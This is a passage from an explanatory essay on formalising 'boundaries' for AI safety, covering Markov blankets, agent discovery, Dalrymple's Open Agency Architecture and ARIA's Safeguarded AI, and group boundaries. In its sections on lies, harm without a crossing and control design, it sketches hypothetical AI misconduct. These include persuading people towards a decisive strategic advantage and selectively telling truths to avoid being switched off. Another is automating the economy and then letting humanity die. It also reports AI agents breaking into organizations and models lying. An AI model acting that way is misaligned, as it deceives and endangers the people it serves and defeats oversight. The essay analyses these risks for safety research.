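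The same happens when Ana stands in the hall and might go to the kitchen or the garden. Waiting to see which way she goes does not help, because a blanket is a property of the model before anyone knows the values of the variables. A modeller could avoid the problem by including a variable for "Ana, wherever she is". But the modeller must already have found Ana to build that model, so the blanket is no longer needed to find her. Demski credited the argument to a colleague, Sam Eisenstat.

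John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that the objection applies only to blankets made of fixed pieces of the model. He said a blanket can include any quantity that can be calculated from the state of the world, such as the temperature of Ana's skin, which remains well defined when she walks into the garden. Demski accepted this and marked his argument as no longer endorsed. A later note limits the argument to blankets that have to fit a causal model. Critch's definition already allows for movement, because it makes the boundary's state a function of the state of the whole world, and such a function can be defined to pick out a body wherever it is.

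The exchange left two problems open. Wentworth thought the theory still lacked an account of where the agent is, since choosing the right function seems to require knowing that already. Demski disagreed, because someone can know that skin temperature belongs to the blanket without knowing where the skin is. He was more concerned about causation, because Critch needs influence to flow in a definite direction, in through P and out through A. In the physical model, the arrows of cause and effect connect small regions of space. Ana's skin temperature may depend on any of these regions as she moves around, so it has no obvious place among the arrows.

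One commenter suggested building a simpler causal model on top of the physical one, so that every change to the physical model corresponds to a change in the simpler one. This would restore the causal arrows. It would also make much of the definition of a person depend on how the simpler model is built.

### A modelling tool or a fact about the world

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 to simplify calculations. In his diagrams, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Suppose Ana buys cake when she is in a good mood or when the price is low. The blanket of her mood then includes the price, because someone who knows that she bought cake can learn more about her mood from the price. If it was high, she was probably in a good mood. The blanket is useful for prediction, but it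 does not mark Ana's physical boundary, since the price is on a label in a shop.

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue that some scientists have made a similar mistake. They mainly discuss the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who uses Markov blankets to describe the edges of living things. In a 2013 simulation, Friston let particles in a "primordial soup" settle into a blob, recorded which particles affected which, and used the resulting network to locate a blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are part of a scientist's model of the world, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to exist in the world itself. They argue that the mathematics alone cannot establish that a blanket in the model is a physical edge, so anyone who draws that conclusion relies on further assumptions. They do not claim that organisms lack edges.

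Some of this criticism does not apply to Critch, who built his definition independently and rejects Friston's assumption that living things minimize a single quantity. But he does hope that boundaries are relatively objective. He argues, in what he labels speculation, that people with different preferences can agree on boundaries because concepts such as mutual information and causation mean the same to everyone. Bruineberg's distinction shows the limit of this argument, since two observers can agree on the formula for mutual information and still find different boundaries if their models contain different variables.

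Several philosophers and scientists published replies. Sánchez-Cañizares (2022), in *Markov blankets as boundary conditions*, holds that blankets can be the actual boundaries of systems. In his view, whether they are depends on how physics distinguishes a system from its environment, a question that requires a realist philosophy of science to answer. He defends the reality of blankets but largely concedes that the mathematics does not establish it. The commentary *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) instead places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder", because an agent has to represent its own boundary to work out the effects of its own actions.

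An AI that protects people would then have to decide whose view to use. That choice is harder if, as the philosopher Andy Clark argues in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, living agents have neither a unique nor a fixed boundary. For example, a robot that switches off the insulin pump Ana wears has only changed her environment if her boundary is her skin, but it has interfered with her body if the boundary includes the pump.

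Measuring the leaks is not enough to choose between these boundaries. A boundary around a soundproof bedroom with Ana locked inside could leak less than one around her skin, but it would be a poor guide to what she needs protected. Someone has to judge which separations matter, and that is a value judgement, even though every term in the formulas is statistical.

### Finding people in a world model

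Once designers have settled on a definition, the AI still has to find the boundaries that fit it. In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, Zarncke (2025) tried to do this from recorded data without telling the program which variables belonged to which agent. The program discards variables that hardly change and groups the rest by mutual information. It then tests whether each group has a blanket that leaks no more than a small amount, ε. If the test fails, the program tries again with fewer, larger groups. When it succeeds, the program sorts each group's variables into inputs, outputs and interior.

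Zarncke tested the program on simple simulated machines in a shared environment. The program soon merged machines that interacted or shared resources into a single agent. It also merged machines that behaved identically, such as solar panels that all responded to the same sunlight. If it treated people the same way, it might classify a couple who share a home as one agent. One partner's violence against the other would then be an internal event that crosses no boundary.

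The program also needs data about the interior of each agent, which Zarncke notes is not available for humans. To test whether Ana's boundary keeps her thoughts in, an AI would need access to them, and collecting them would itself be exfiltration unless she chose to share them. Zarncke does not claim that the method can yet find agents in real-world data.

Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, replaces the yes-or-no test with a number between 0 and 1 at each point in space for how well a local blanket separates inside from outside. This suits leaky boundaries better, but anyone who wants to prohibit boundary violations must still choose a cut-off.

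*Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), a working draft, argues that in systems under selection pressure, blankets form at the scale where a causal description is most informative. If that is right, an AI could calculate how detailed its description should be. It might find several appropriate scales, though, since natural selection has shaped both cells and whole organisms.

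Experiments can reveal more than recorded data. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A company that sets prices is an agent because it would adapt if its customers became more sensitive to price, whereas a rock blocking a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

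Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips in the wrong direction 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. Suppose an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. Going right would now succeed only 30% of the time, so the mouse switches to the left, which shows that its choice depends on where the cheese is.

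The experimenter can also find out what the mouse cares about for its own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such tests into an algorithm that changes how one variable works while holding the others fixed, checks what adapts, and labels some variables as decisions and others as goals. They prove that the labels are correct under five assumptions, including that every agent always makes the best available choice. Under weaker conditions, the algorithm still finds the decisions but may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

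Humans usually pass the test easily, because an experimenter can simply tell them what has changed. Other cases depend on what the experimenter counts as part of the system. A thermostat does not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. A person in a coma would also fail the test, although she still needs protection.

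*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticizes the method for leaving a central term undefined. The algorithm requires separate variables for how each part of the system works, but a modeller can describe the same system with or without them. The algorithm finds an agent in one description and none in the other. The paper also calls the algorithm theoretical rather than practical.

Even a practical version would not give an AI everything that Critch's definition requires. It would identify decisions and goals but not skin, organs or memories, so the AI would still have to work out which parts of the world make up Ana's interior. The AI would also have to change the consequences of her actions to see how she reacts. Doing this in real life would be intrusive, and doing it inside the world model would work only if the model already predicted her reactions correctly.

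Using the method to identify an agent also involves finding out what the agent is trying to achieve. An AI that used it to locate Ana's boundary would recognize turning a door handle as her decision because she turns a different handle when the garden moves. By then the AI would have learned that she wants to be in the garden, and boundaries were supposed to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary.

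## Turning boundaries into a rule for AI

An AI that could locate Ana's boundary perfectly would still need a rule about what it may do to her. David Dalrymple proposed one in December 2022, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He wanted an AI that could end the period in which badly designed AI threatens humanity's survival, without creating a worse danger. He thought a short list of prohibitions could make such an AI safe, largely because Critch and Garrabrant had made progress in defining boundaries.

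### Checking plans before anyone acts on them

Dalrymple's design separates learning, planning and acting. Some AI services build a model of the world and help people express their requirements in terms of that model. A planner searches for a policy that meets those requirements, and a separate program tries to prove that the policy meets them. Other AI systems may help with the proof, but they can affect only how long it takes, not whether it is correct. People's representatives then review the policy and decide whether to put it into effect.

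The safety requirements depend on Dalrymple's deontic sufficiency hypothesis. He conjectures that it is feasible to keep a set of understandable features near zero, and that doing so would make existential safety highly probable. Each feature assigns a number to a possible future, where 0 means that the future is free of a particular kind of harm. In a comment on *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, he called boundary violations his "current best hope" for such features.

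Deciding what counts as "near 0" is a moral choice. If one feature is the fraction of humanity that the AI kills, a value of 0.001 means eight million deaths. Dalrymple's formula for a night watchman avoids this problem by scoring only the worst-off citizen. But if one person suffers a severe injury that the AI cannot prevent, the AI can injure others less severely without changing the score.

The world model is a set of models, because nobody can be sure that any single one is right. A plan has to pass in all of them. Suppose the limit on the chance of a serious violation is 1%, and a plan's estimated chance is 0.1%, 0.3% and 2% in three models. The plan fails because 2% is over the limit, even though the average is 0.8%. Dalrymple hopes that for any plan with a concealed harmful effect, at least one model will reveal it. If none of the models includes the chemistry by which a new material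 poisons people, the program could produce a valid proof that a deadly plan is safe.

The features also describe futures of limited length. Dalrymple suggests that the main policy might run for some decades, so that the AI doesn't settle the world's arrangements permanently. But a substance that makes people ill after forty years would pass a check that covers only thirty.

Dalrymple would initially score the AI only on the difference its own actions make, while it builds infrastructure across the planet. After that, violations by anyone would count, so the AI would have to defend people as well as leave them alone.

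### What became of the proposal

By early 2024, Dalrymple expected boundaries to cover a good part of safety but not all of it. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he agreed that designers would have to specify some things separately, such as clean water and air. He also called the mathematics "clearly inadequate" in one respect, because it assumes a single clock for the whole world. The interviewer, Chris Lakin, was preparing two workshops for that year, one on the concept and one on the mathematics. His collection *Boundaries (membranes) for AI safety* includes a retrospective on the mathematics workshop.

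In March 2024, Dalrymple marked the original design as largely outdated. His plan for Safeguarded AI, a programme with about £50 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, had replaced it. According to Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a revision of that plan, the programme originally set out to show that advanced AI could deliver economic value in business- and safety-critical fields. Success would have supported the method of checking an AI's work, but it would not have shown that a short list of features can protect humanity.

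ARIA later dropped the part of the programme closest to the 2022 design. Its *TA2 Phase 2 Programme Solicitation Call* (2025) invited a team to spend 2026 and 2027 developing a general method for using AI under such safeguards. In November 2025, however, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme would expand its mathematical tools instead of investing in specialised AI systems to use them, because general-purpose AI had advanced so quickly. The funding page for *Safeguarded AI* now lists that part as cancelled. Dalrymple has become a technical advisor and Ammann has taken over as director. The programme now concentrates on mathematical assurance and cybersecurity.

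Dalrymple's view of AI has changed even more. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a 2026 exchange with Gabriel Alfour, he argued that the best language models understand what it means to be good, though they do not reliably act on it. He thinks they learned this while learning nearly every other human concept, and that this makes alignment much easier than he had expected. In another 2026 conversation, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he put the remaining risk at 5–8%, which he still considers unacceptable. *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview by The Cognitive Revolution, gives his estimate as 5%.

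This is a large change for Dalrymple, whose 2022 design avoided relying on an AI's good character, and others can't easily check his evidence for it. He said that talking to language models had restored his confidence, and that existing benchmarks do not capture the quality he has in mind. Alfour replied that the same models regularly lie to him.

Dalrymple did not mention the boundary rule in the conversation about language models and ethics. He still valued non-coercion, which fits the rule. But he also called optimizing a single measure of the world "essentially, the root of all evil", although his night watchman would maximize a single score. He added that all value and meaning come from the overlap between individuals, which is hard to square with defending boundaries. He seems to have stopped relying on the rule without having found it false.

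### Eight cases

To apply the rule, an AI needs a test for violations. Dalrymple gave one in January 2024, in reply to a reader of Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. His test compares a simple model of Ana, in which the world affects her only through her senses, with one in which anything can affect anything. An act violates her boundary if the simple model is less accurate, relative to the other, than it would have been without the act.

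The reader asked about enclosing a person's house in concrete while she is inside. Suppose the simple model gives Ana a 99% chance of getting out each time she tries to leave. Once the concrete has set, every attempt fails, although the model gave failure a probability of only 1%. The model's error is log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 6.6 bits per attempt, while a model that accounts for the concrete makes no error. Dalrymple therefore judged that enclosing the house was "probably" a violation.

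But nothing has entered Ana's body, so the concrete could score zero on Critch's measure of infiltration. Dalrymple reaches his verdict because he assumes, in his simple model, that people can normally walk out into the street. He added that more concrete makes no difference if somebody is already effectively a prisoner. The error would be 6.6 bits with or without it, so an AI that reinforced another jailer's walls would not count as violating a boundary.

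The table applies the rule to eight cases. Some verdicts are Dalrymple's own, and the others follow from his test or Critch's definition.

| Case | Verdict of the rule | Common moral view |
|---|---|---|
| Stabbing someone to death | Violation | Wrong |
| Releasing a deadly pathogen | Violation | Wrong |
| Leaving a curable cancer untreated | Permitted | Wrong if helping is easy |
| Vaccinating people against their will | Violation | Disputed |
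| Breathing out carbon dioxide near someone | Negligible violation, or none | Harmless |
| A cell taking in food or a virus | Unclear, since the cell admits both | Food is good for it, the virus is not |
| Telling a persuasive lie | Usually permitted | Usually wrong |
| Shutting down systems that people depend on | Permitted | Wrong |

The rule matches common morality on stabbing and pathogens, the cases on this list that most resemble the usual pictures of an AI catastrophe. Its result for cancer is harsh but defensible for a rule that is meant only to prevent disaster. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, Dalrymple expected his design to protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

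Exhaled carbon dioxide enters other people's lungs without passing through their senses, so strictly speaking it crosses their boundaries. Dalrymple's test can excuse it as part of a body's normal "operating conditions". One reader asked how much of a toxin this exemption would allow, for example a little ethanol or a lot. The size of the prediction error is a poor guide, because a harmless dye can change a body more noticeably than a small dose of something that causes cancer years later. So somebody has to set a limit for each substance based on the harm it does.

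The food and virus example comes from a reader who pointed out that a virus often gets into a cell because the cell lets it in. He could not see how the virus differed from food "as long as we're not allowed to refer to preferences". Critch's definition partly explains the difference. A virus takes over the cell's machinery, so the cell's own decision process no longer explains what the cell does, whereas food leaves that process working. But an antidepressant can also change how a person makes decisions, and many patients take one for that reason.

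Vaccination shows how much the number of violations depends on what the AI counts. Suppose an epidemic would infect 300 people in a town of 1,000 and kill 10 of them, and vaccinating everyone by force would prevent this. If only the AI's own violations count, forced vaccination involves 1,000 violations and standing by involves none. If all violations count equally, including infections, the totals are 1,000 and 300, so the AI should still stand by.

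*Boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* suggests instead that preventing the destruction of a boundary is more important than preventing a crossing. Injecting someone with harmless saline crosses their boundary, while injecting them with a deadly poison destroys it. An AI that counted only destroyed boundaries would vaccinate everyone, because that would result in 0 deaths rather than 10. Many people would agree with that decision, but it depends on judging that an unwanted injection matters far less than a death.

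### Lies that leave the boundary intact

A lie can control what someone does without making her less predictable. Suppose Ana leaves the house 95% of the time when she hears there is a gas leak. If the robot falsely announces one, she is just as likely to leave. The simple model, in which she responds to what she hears, therefore predicts her behavior with no more error when the robot lies than when it tells the truth.

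Dalrymple's answers to the reader's questions confirm this. If someone uses the effect of an advertisement a person has just seen to sell her a bad deal, Dalrymple counts this as "definitely not" a violation. If the seller showed her the advertisement himself, that might be a violation, but only if the advertisement worked in ways that ordinary human contact does not. Dalrymple called this a weak point of the concept and asked for additional rules against psychological harm.

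The gap could be large enough for a catastrophe. In their dialogue, Alfour asked Dalrymple about language-model agents that could persuade nine people in ten to do most things within five minutes. Dalrymple gave a 20–60% chance that this ability would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the agents could overcome any opposition. He gave only 5–15% for agents that could run robot factories without supervision and make more of themselves. A rule that stops AI from crossing boundaries by physical force but lets it persuade people to open them would therefore miss the route to power he considered more likely to work.

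Dalrymple suggested forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people. Less capable AI supervisors, isolated from the outside world, would examine each proposed action and reject any that carried a meaningful message. Designers would not need a theory of what counts as manipulation, but the ban would stop the AI from warning a town about a flood. The supervisors would have to judge silent actions too, since drivers who see that a bridge has been closed will infer that it may be unsafe. If designers made an exception for useful warnings, the supervisors would need to know which messages people would want to receive.

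A narrower rule could prohibit only deception. Dalrymple mentions such a criterion and notes that it requires the AI to model people's mental states as beliefs about the world. The AI would then need a detailed account of how Ana thinks. Even with that account, the rule would not catch an AI that tells the truth selectively, for example by mentioning every risk of switching it off and none of the risks of leaving it on. To decide whether the selection is fair, someone has to judge which facts matter to Ana's decision.

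### Harm without a crossing

An AI can also kill people without touching them. When the reader asked about destroying all of someone's food sources, Dalrymple said this was "almost surely not" a boundary violation. He said withholding a cure from a dying person was "definitely not" one, because failing to help has the same effect as doing nothing. Another reader asked whether this was still true if the disease was about to violate the person's boundary. It might not be in the later phase of Dalrymple's design, when the AI would have to prevent violations from any source. The rule would still not cover starvation, because nothing enters the body.

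A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* described how an AI could destroy humanity while respecting every boundary. The AI automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, then stops maintaining the machines and lets everyone die. This is a counterexample to the idea that boundary features are enough for existential safety.

Comparing the outcome with a world in which the AI never existed does not solve the problem. Suppose 10 people a year in some region died for lack of insulin before an AI took over production, and 1,000 a year die after it stops. Stopping has no effect compared with the AI doing nothing from now on, but it causes 990 extra deaths a year compared with a world without the AI. Both comparisons still give a boundary score of 0, because those people die from a lack of insulin in their own bodies.

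A defender of the boundary approach replied to the commenter that breaking a promise of support would be a kind of theft, because people had made plans around the promise and it had in a sense become theirs. This argument would cover an AI that had signed a contract to keep the machines running, but not one that had been useful for so long that nobody kept the old factories open, unless people's expectations also count as part of their boundaries.

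Dalrymple's remedy is to require certain goods as well as prohibit violations. He mentions clean water, food and a habitable atmosphere, and elsewhere suggests that everyone should have the resources for at least their previous standard of living. The AI can measure such things without asking anyone what they want. But the list has to include insulin for a person with diabetes and electricity for someone on a ventilator, and it grows as people depend on more systems. "Previous standard of living" also leaves unclear what someone who was already hungry should receive.

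Boundaries could also cover more of the world. Lakin suggested that if they included property, destroying someone's food might count as a violation. The reader replied that his own food belonged to a farmer. One commenter proposed that a boundary include everything a person cares about, but the AI would then have to find out what that is. Without this extension, the rule would allow an AI to hurt a man by secretly creating and tormenting minds he would care about.

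One critic of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* suspected that every definition of a boundary faces this trade-off. A small boundary leaves easy ways to harm the person without crossing it, but if boundaries are large, people cross one another's all the time, and only some notion of implied consent can separate acceptable crossings from unacceptable ones. Another commenter pointed out that he had not proved this for every possible definition, but the remedies above fit the pattern well.

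### Consent as an exception

An exception for consent would allow surgery, voluntary vaccination and dinner guests. Critch hopes to develop *boundary protocols*, procedures by which people could open their boundaries safely. Dalrymple thought the protocols would be better than his own version of the rule if they worked, but he did not know how to work out the mathematics.

The simplest formal exception would let the AI cross Ana's boundary after she had said yes. The AI could detect the word without knowing her reasons, but it would still need to know what she had agreed to, because permission to remove her appendix does not cover removing a kidney. A form listing every permitted cut would be safer, but the surgeon would not have permission to respond if something unexpected happened. The AI would have to work out what Ana would have wanted in cases the form did not cover.

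If the rule permits lies, the exception for consent also weakens it, because an AI could get Ana's permission by lying, as the nurse did. The rule would have to require informed consent, which brings back the problem of deception.

Individual consent is also impractical for anything that affects everyone. If an AI wanted to release a harmless substance into the air to stop an epidemic and 99.9% of the world's people agreed, eight million would still refuse. Requiring unanimity would rule out the plan, while majority rule would cross the boundaries of those who refused. Babies and unconscious patients can't answer, so someone else has to decide what is good for them.

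### Adding a measure of power

Designers could also combine the boundary rule with a floor on human power. Suppose Ana's four doors come to depend on motors that the robot maintains. If it stops maintaining them and all four stay shut, nothing crosses her boundary, but her power falls from 2 bits to 0. The floor would forbid the robot from stopping. The boundary rule would forbid some ways of raising her power, such as implanting a device in her brain while she sleeps.

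The floor is less reliable against lies. If the robot convinces Ana that the garden is full of wasps and she never goes there again, her goal-attainment power falls to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. A floor of 2 bits would prevent the lie, but a floor of 1.5 bits would allow it. Her empowerment, which ignores her beliefs, would stay at 2 bits. Some lies even increase measured power, as in Heitzig and Potham's example of two people who each expect the other to push ahead, so no floor would prevent them.

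A floor also allows Ana to grow more dependent on the robot, because she keeps her 2 bits for as long as the robot expects to maintain the motors. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot should plan as if it might stop working at any time. That would help, because it gives the robot a reason to leave her a handle she can turn by hand.

The combination needs everything that each part needs: a boundary for every person, a list of goals, a time horizon and a model of how people make mistakes. Designers must also decide which part takes priority when the two conflict. For example, the floor requires compulsory vaccination if nothing else can stop an epidemic that threatens to push people below it, but the boundary rule forbids the injections.

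## Boundaries of communities, institutions and cultures

An AI could destroy a society's institutions without crossing the bodily boundary of any living person. Suppose it takes over the work of every court, parliament, university and newspaper, and they all close without anyone being harmed. A rule that keeps each person's power above a minimum might also fail to prevent this, since abolishing an election can raise every voter's measured power. But a world of healthy people who have no working institutions, and no longer know how to rebuild them, could reasonably count as a catastrophe.

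Critch's approach can cover such losses because he does not limit boundaries to people. The living systems in *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) include workplaces, social groups that keep apart from each other, and countries whose governments are too divided to act as one agent. Critch argues that the risk of extinction from AI depends on boundaries around territories and computer networks as well as those around bodies and minds. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* treats humanity as a single living system, which AI should respect and perhaps help to survive.

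Protecting individuals can also fail to protect a minority, even when all its institutions stay open. In *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, the political philosopher Will Kymlicka (1998) argues that individual human rights do not ensure justice between ethnic groups. One of his examples is internal migration. Suppose a minority has 60,000 of the 100,000 voters in its home region, and the national government persuades 30,000 voters from the majority to settle there. The settlers have only moved house, but the minority now has 46% of the votes and may lose control of its own schools.

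### Which channels belong to a group

Ana's eyes and mouth are obvious channels for perception and action, but a group has no obvious equivalent. Suppose a trader tells 20 people in a village of 100 one piece of news each, and each piece was as likely to be false as true. If every villager's ears count among the village's channels of perception, infiltration is zero. The village's boundary is then little more than its members' boundaries combined, so protecting it adds almost nothing to protecting theirs. If only official announcements to the village council count, the same conversations amount to 20 bits of infiltration, and the measure treats gossip with a trader like the hidden transmitter in Ana's wall.

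The same choice determines how an AI would treat a whistleblower. An employee who tells a regulator that her firm is dumping waste does so by her own action, so nothing leaks across her personal boundary. But if the firm communicates only through its press office, she has exfiltrated information from the firm.

Most research that follows Friston avoids this difficulty by specifying in advance where a Markov blanket lies, according to *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025). An AI that protects groups would need a way to find their boundaries.

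### Individuals at every level

*The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) defines an individual as an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. The definition is intended to work even for visitors to another planet, who would have to identify living things without knowing what to expect. Individuality in this sense comes in degrees and can occur at any level, from molecules to cultures, and one individual can contain others. An ant colony qualifies even though most of its workers never reproduce, because the colony as a whole persists and adapts.

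They call their simplest measure *organismal individuality*:

A* = I(S′; S)

S is the present state of the group and S′ is its next state. A second quantity measures how much the environment E adds to a prediction based on the group alone:

nC = I(S′; E | S)

A card game shows how these measures work. Ana has three cards, Ben has four and Cal has one. Each card is randomly marked yes or no. Every day, Ana swaps her three cards for three of Ben's, and Cal swaps his card for Ben's fourth. Knowing Ana's cards today doesn't help predict the cards she will hold tomorrow, so her A* is zero. Ana and Ben keep six cards between them, so their joint A* is 6 bits.

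| Group | Information carried forward (A*) | Information added from outside (nC) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Ben | 0 bits | 4 bits |
| Cal | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Ana and Cal | 0 bits | 4 bits |
| Ben and Cal | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Ana and Ben | 6 bits | 1 bit |
| All three | 8 bits | 0 bits |

Real people would score far above zero, since their memories last from one day to the next. But the example shows that the measure gives people no special status. The couple and the pair of colleagues each qualify as an individual to some degree, and Ben belongs to both. A single organism may also contain such overlaps. *A Matter of Time* (2026) describes living things as having many nested and partly overlapping blankets instead of one.

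The number of possible boundaries grows quickly with the number of people. Bourrat (2023), in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, notes that there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and its environment. If each person is one variable, three people give six possible divisions, and twenty give more than a million.

We can't tell from the scores alone which division is right, because a group's score never falls when it gains members. Krakauer and his co-authors show this for A* and a related measure of individuality, and conclude that precise boundaries would require a penalty for size. In the card game, a penalty of 1 bit per member leaves the trio with 5 bits and the couple with 4, so the boundary includes all three players. A penalty of 2.5 bits per member leaves the trio with 0.5 bits and the couple with 1, so the boundary excludes Cal.

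Dividing each score by the number of members also puts the couple ahead, with 3 bits per member against about 2.7 for the trio. Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, adjusted for size when they applied A* to simulated species that evolved together. Groups of five or six species scored highest at low mutation rates, but single species scored highest when mutation was nearly fast enough to prevent any stable population. So even with a fixed rule for size, the best-scoring level can change with the conditions.

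Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, suggests a way to avoid relying on one setting. He works with cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules, and notes that without some constraint the whole grid would trivially be one individual. He varies a threshold, observes which individuals split and merge, and treats a split that persists over a wide range as stronger evidence of separate individuals. Applied loosely to the card game, this approach would favour the trio, who win at any penalty from 0 to 2 bits per member, while the couple win only from 2 to 3.

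That makes the result less arbitrary, but a group that is easy to detect may not be worth protecting. A prison gang may survive every change of membership, while a new village library might close without a few volunteers. Bourrat argues that biologists choose ways of grouping that make predictions easier or more accurate. An epidemiologist might therefore group Ben with his colleagues and a tax office might group him with Ana, but neither has reason to think that its grouping identifies what an AI should defend.

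### Firms, states and cultures

Designers can avoid most of this difficulty for a firm or a computer network, because people have already written down its boundaries. A company register lists the directors, contracts identify the staff, and access rules set out who may open which files. In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several outside organizations, and people could recognize the intrusions without a theory of what those organizations valued.

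Causal measurements alone may not distinguish a thief who types a stolen password from the employee who owns it, because both can produce the same network traffic. An AI also has to know whom the firm has chosen to let in. The same is true of a person's boundaries, but a firm's access rules record the choice.

Written limits also leave some people in an unclear position, such as a cleaner who works in a firm's building every night for a subcontractor. *Toward a critical study of boundaries in and around organizations* (Dobusch, Islam and colleagues, 2025) treats such limits as political because they affect people who end up at the margins. An AI that enforced every limit exactly as the firm wrote it would side with the firm in any dispute with the cleaner.

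States also have written borders, but two states may record their shared border differently. Critch is interested in boundaries partly because of bargaining theory, in which each side needs a fallback if the talks fail. Two people who cannot agree can go home, as long as each home is safe from the other person. When two states dispute a border, however, they disagree about where each one's territory ends, so the border cannot define what each side falls back on.

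Critch suggests checking, before a negotiation, whether a physical barrier already separates the two sides, whether a convention protects it, and whether they would have agreed to respect it "behind a veil of ignorance", meaning before they knew which side they would be on. An AI could observe barriers and conventions, but it would need a theory of fairness to work out what people would have agreed to behind the veil.

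An AI that identified boundaries only by the flow of influence would tend to accept old conquests. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia in 1940, but the United States and other governments never recognized the annexation. A map of the movement of orders, goods and soldiers in 1985 would still have put Estonia inside the Soviet Union. On that map, Estonian independence in 1991 looks like damage to the Soviet boundary, although most Estonians saw it as restoring their country's own.

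The boundary of a culture is even harder to define, because a culture has no list of members and no one who controls entry, and much of it came from elsewhere. Italian cooks, for example, had no tomatoes until ships brought them from the Americas. An AI that had kept foreign influence out of Italy in 1500 would have preserved a cuisine that few Italians today would recognize.

Krakauer's measure would also favour the wrong kind of persistence. Suppose one town cycles through eight festivals in a fixed order, one each year, and another picks one of the eight at random each year. This year's festival determines next year's in the first town, so its A* is 3 bits, while the second town's A* is zero. If the first town's people got bored with the fixed order and started choosing at random, the measure would register a complete loss of individuality. An AI that maximized A* would have a reason to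 keep them repeating the old sequence.

### When a group's boundary traps its members

When several agents form a larger one, some interactions that used to cross a boundary become internal. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) gives conditions under which a set of agents has a collective Markov blanket, including that the agents affect one another only through their own blankets. The parts of those blankets that face other members then become part of the group's interior, and only the parts that face outward form the collective blanket. This is useful for designing teams of robots, but in a human community it places a father who locks up his daughter within the collective interior. The same happens with a violent partner if a program classifies the couple as one agent. A rule that protected only the community's boundary might even count the daughter's rescue by outsiders as a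 violation.

Guarding the daughter's boundary as well would solve this case only if designers gave it priority over the community's. The theory of nested individuals gives no reason for that priority. Most people would justify it on the moral ground that a community can suffer only through its members.

In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Kymlicka sorts such conflicts in more detail by separating *external protections*, which shield a group from the decisions of the larger society, from *internal restrictions*, which limit what its own members may do. He thinks liberals should accept external protections where they make groups more equal, but should reject internal restrictions that limit members' basic freedoms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Quebec's limits on the use of English as an example of an external protection, since they restrict people outside the French-speaking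 minority. Its example of an internal restriction is a rule of the Pueblo, a Native American people, that excludes the children of women who marry outside the group.

This distinction suits a boundary proposal because it depends largely on the direction of influence. An AI could check whether a rule blocks something from outside or controls something inside. But many rules do both. Quebec's language law also stops most French-speaking parents from sending their children to English-language public schools. If a community forbids its members to sell land to outsiders, a mining company cannot buy up the village, but a family also cannot use its field as security for a bank loan. To judge such a rule, somebody has to decide whether the protection is worth the restriction.

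The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would give groups no special rights. In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), he argues that groups form and change in response to laws and politics, and he gives priority to individuals' freedom to associate and to leave. A community may then live by very strict rules as long as it lets anyone leave. This would be much simpler for an AI than protecting cultures, because it would only have to ensure that people could leave and that an outside society would take them in.

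Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, objected in *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002) that the people with the strongest reasons to leave a community are often the least able to. In many traditional communities, girls receive less schooling than boys, marry younger and grow up expecting to obey. A woman who leaves may also lose her family and everyone she knows. Okin thought it unfair to make her choose between those losses and unequal treatment at home.

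Goal-attainment power can express part of this objection. Consider a brother and sister who can each stay in their village or try to settle in the city. He went to school and would succeed 90% of the time, while she cannot read and would succeed 20% of the time. If staying is certain to succeed, ζ is 2 and there is no discount, his power is log₂(1 + 0.9²) = 0.86 bits and hers is log₂(1 + 0.2²) = 0.06 bits. Both are equally free to leave, and nothing has crossed her boundary, but she has almost no choice. Her family would also refuse to speak to her again if she left, which the calculation leaves out unless the list of goals includes living in the city and still seeing her parents.

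An AI could increase a villager's power by teaching her to read, perhaps against the elders' wishes. Kymlicka's position would limit how it did so. He holds that outsiders who object to a national minority's internal restrictions should usually rely on persuasion and incentives, and should use force only against gross abuses such as slavery. Even persuasion might be too much if the AI could talk most people into most things.

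### Who can say yes for a group

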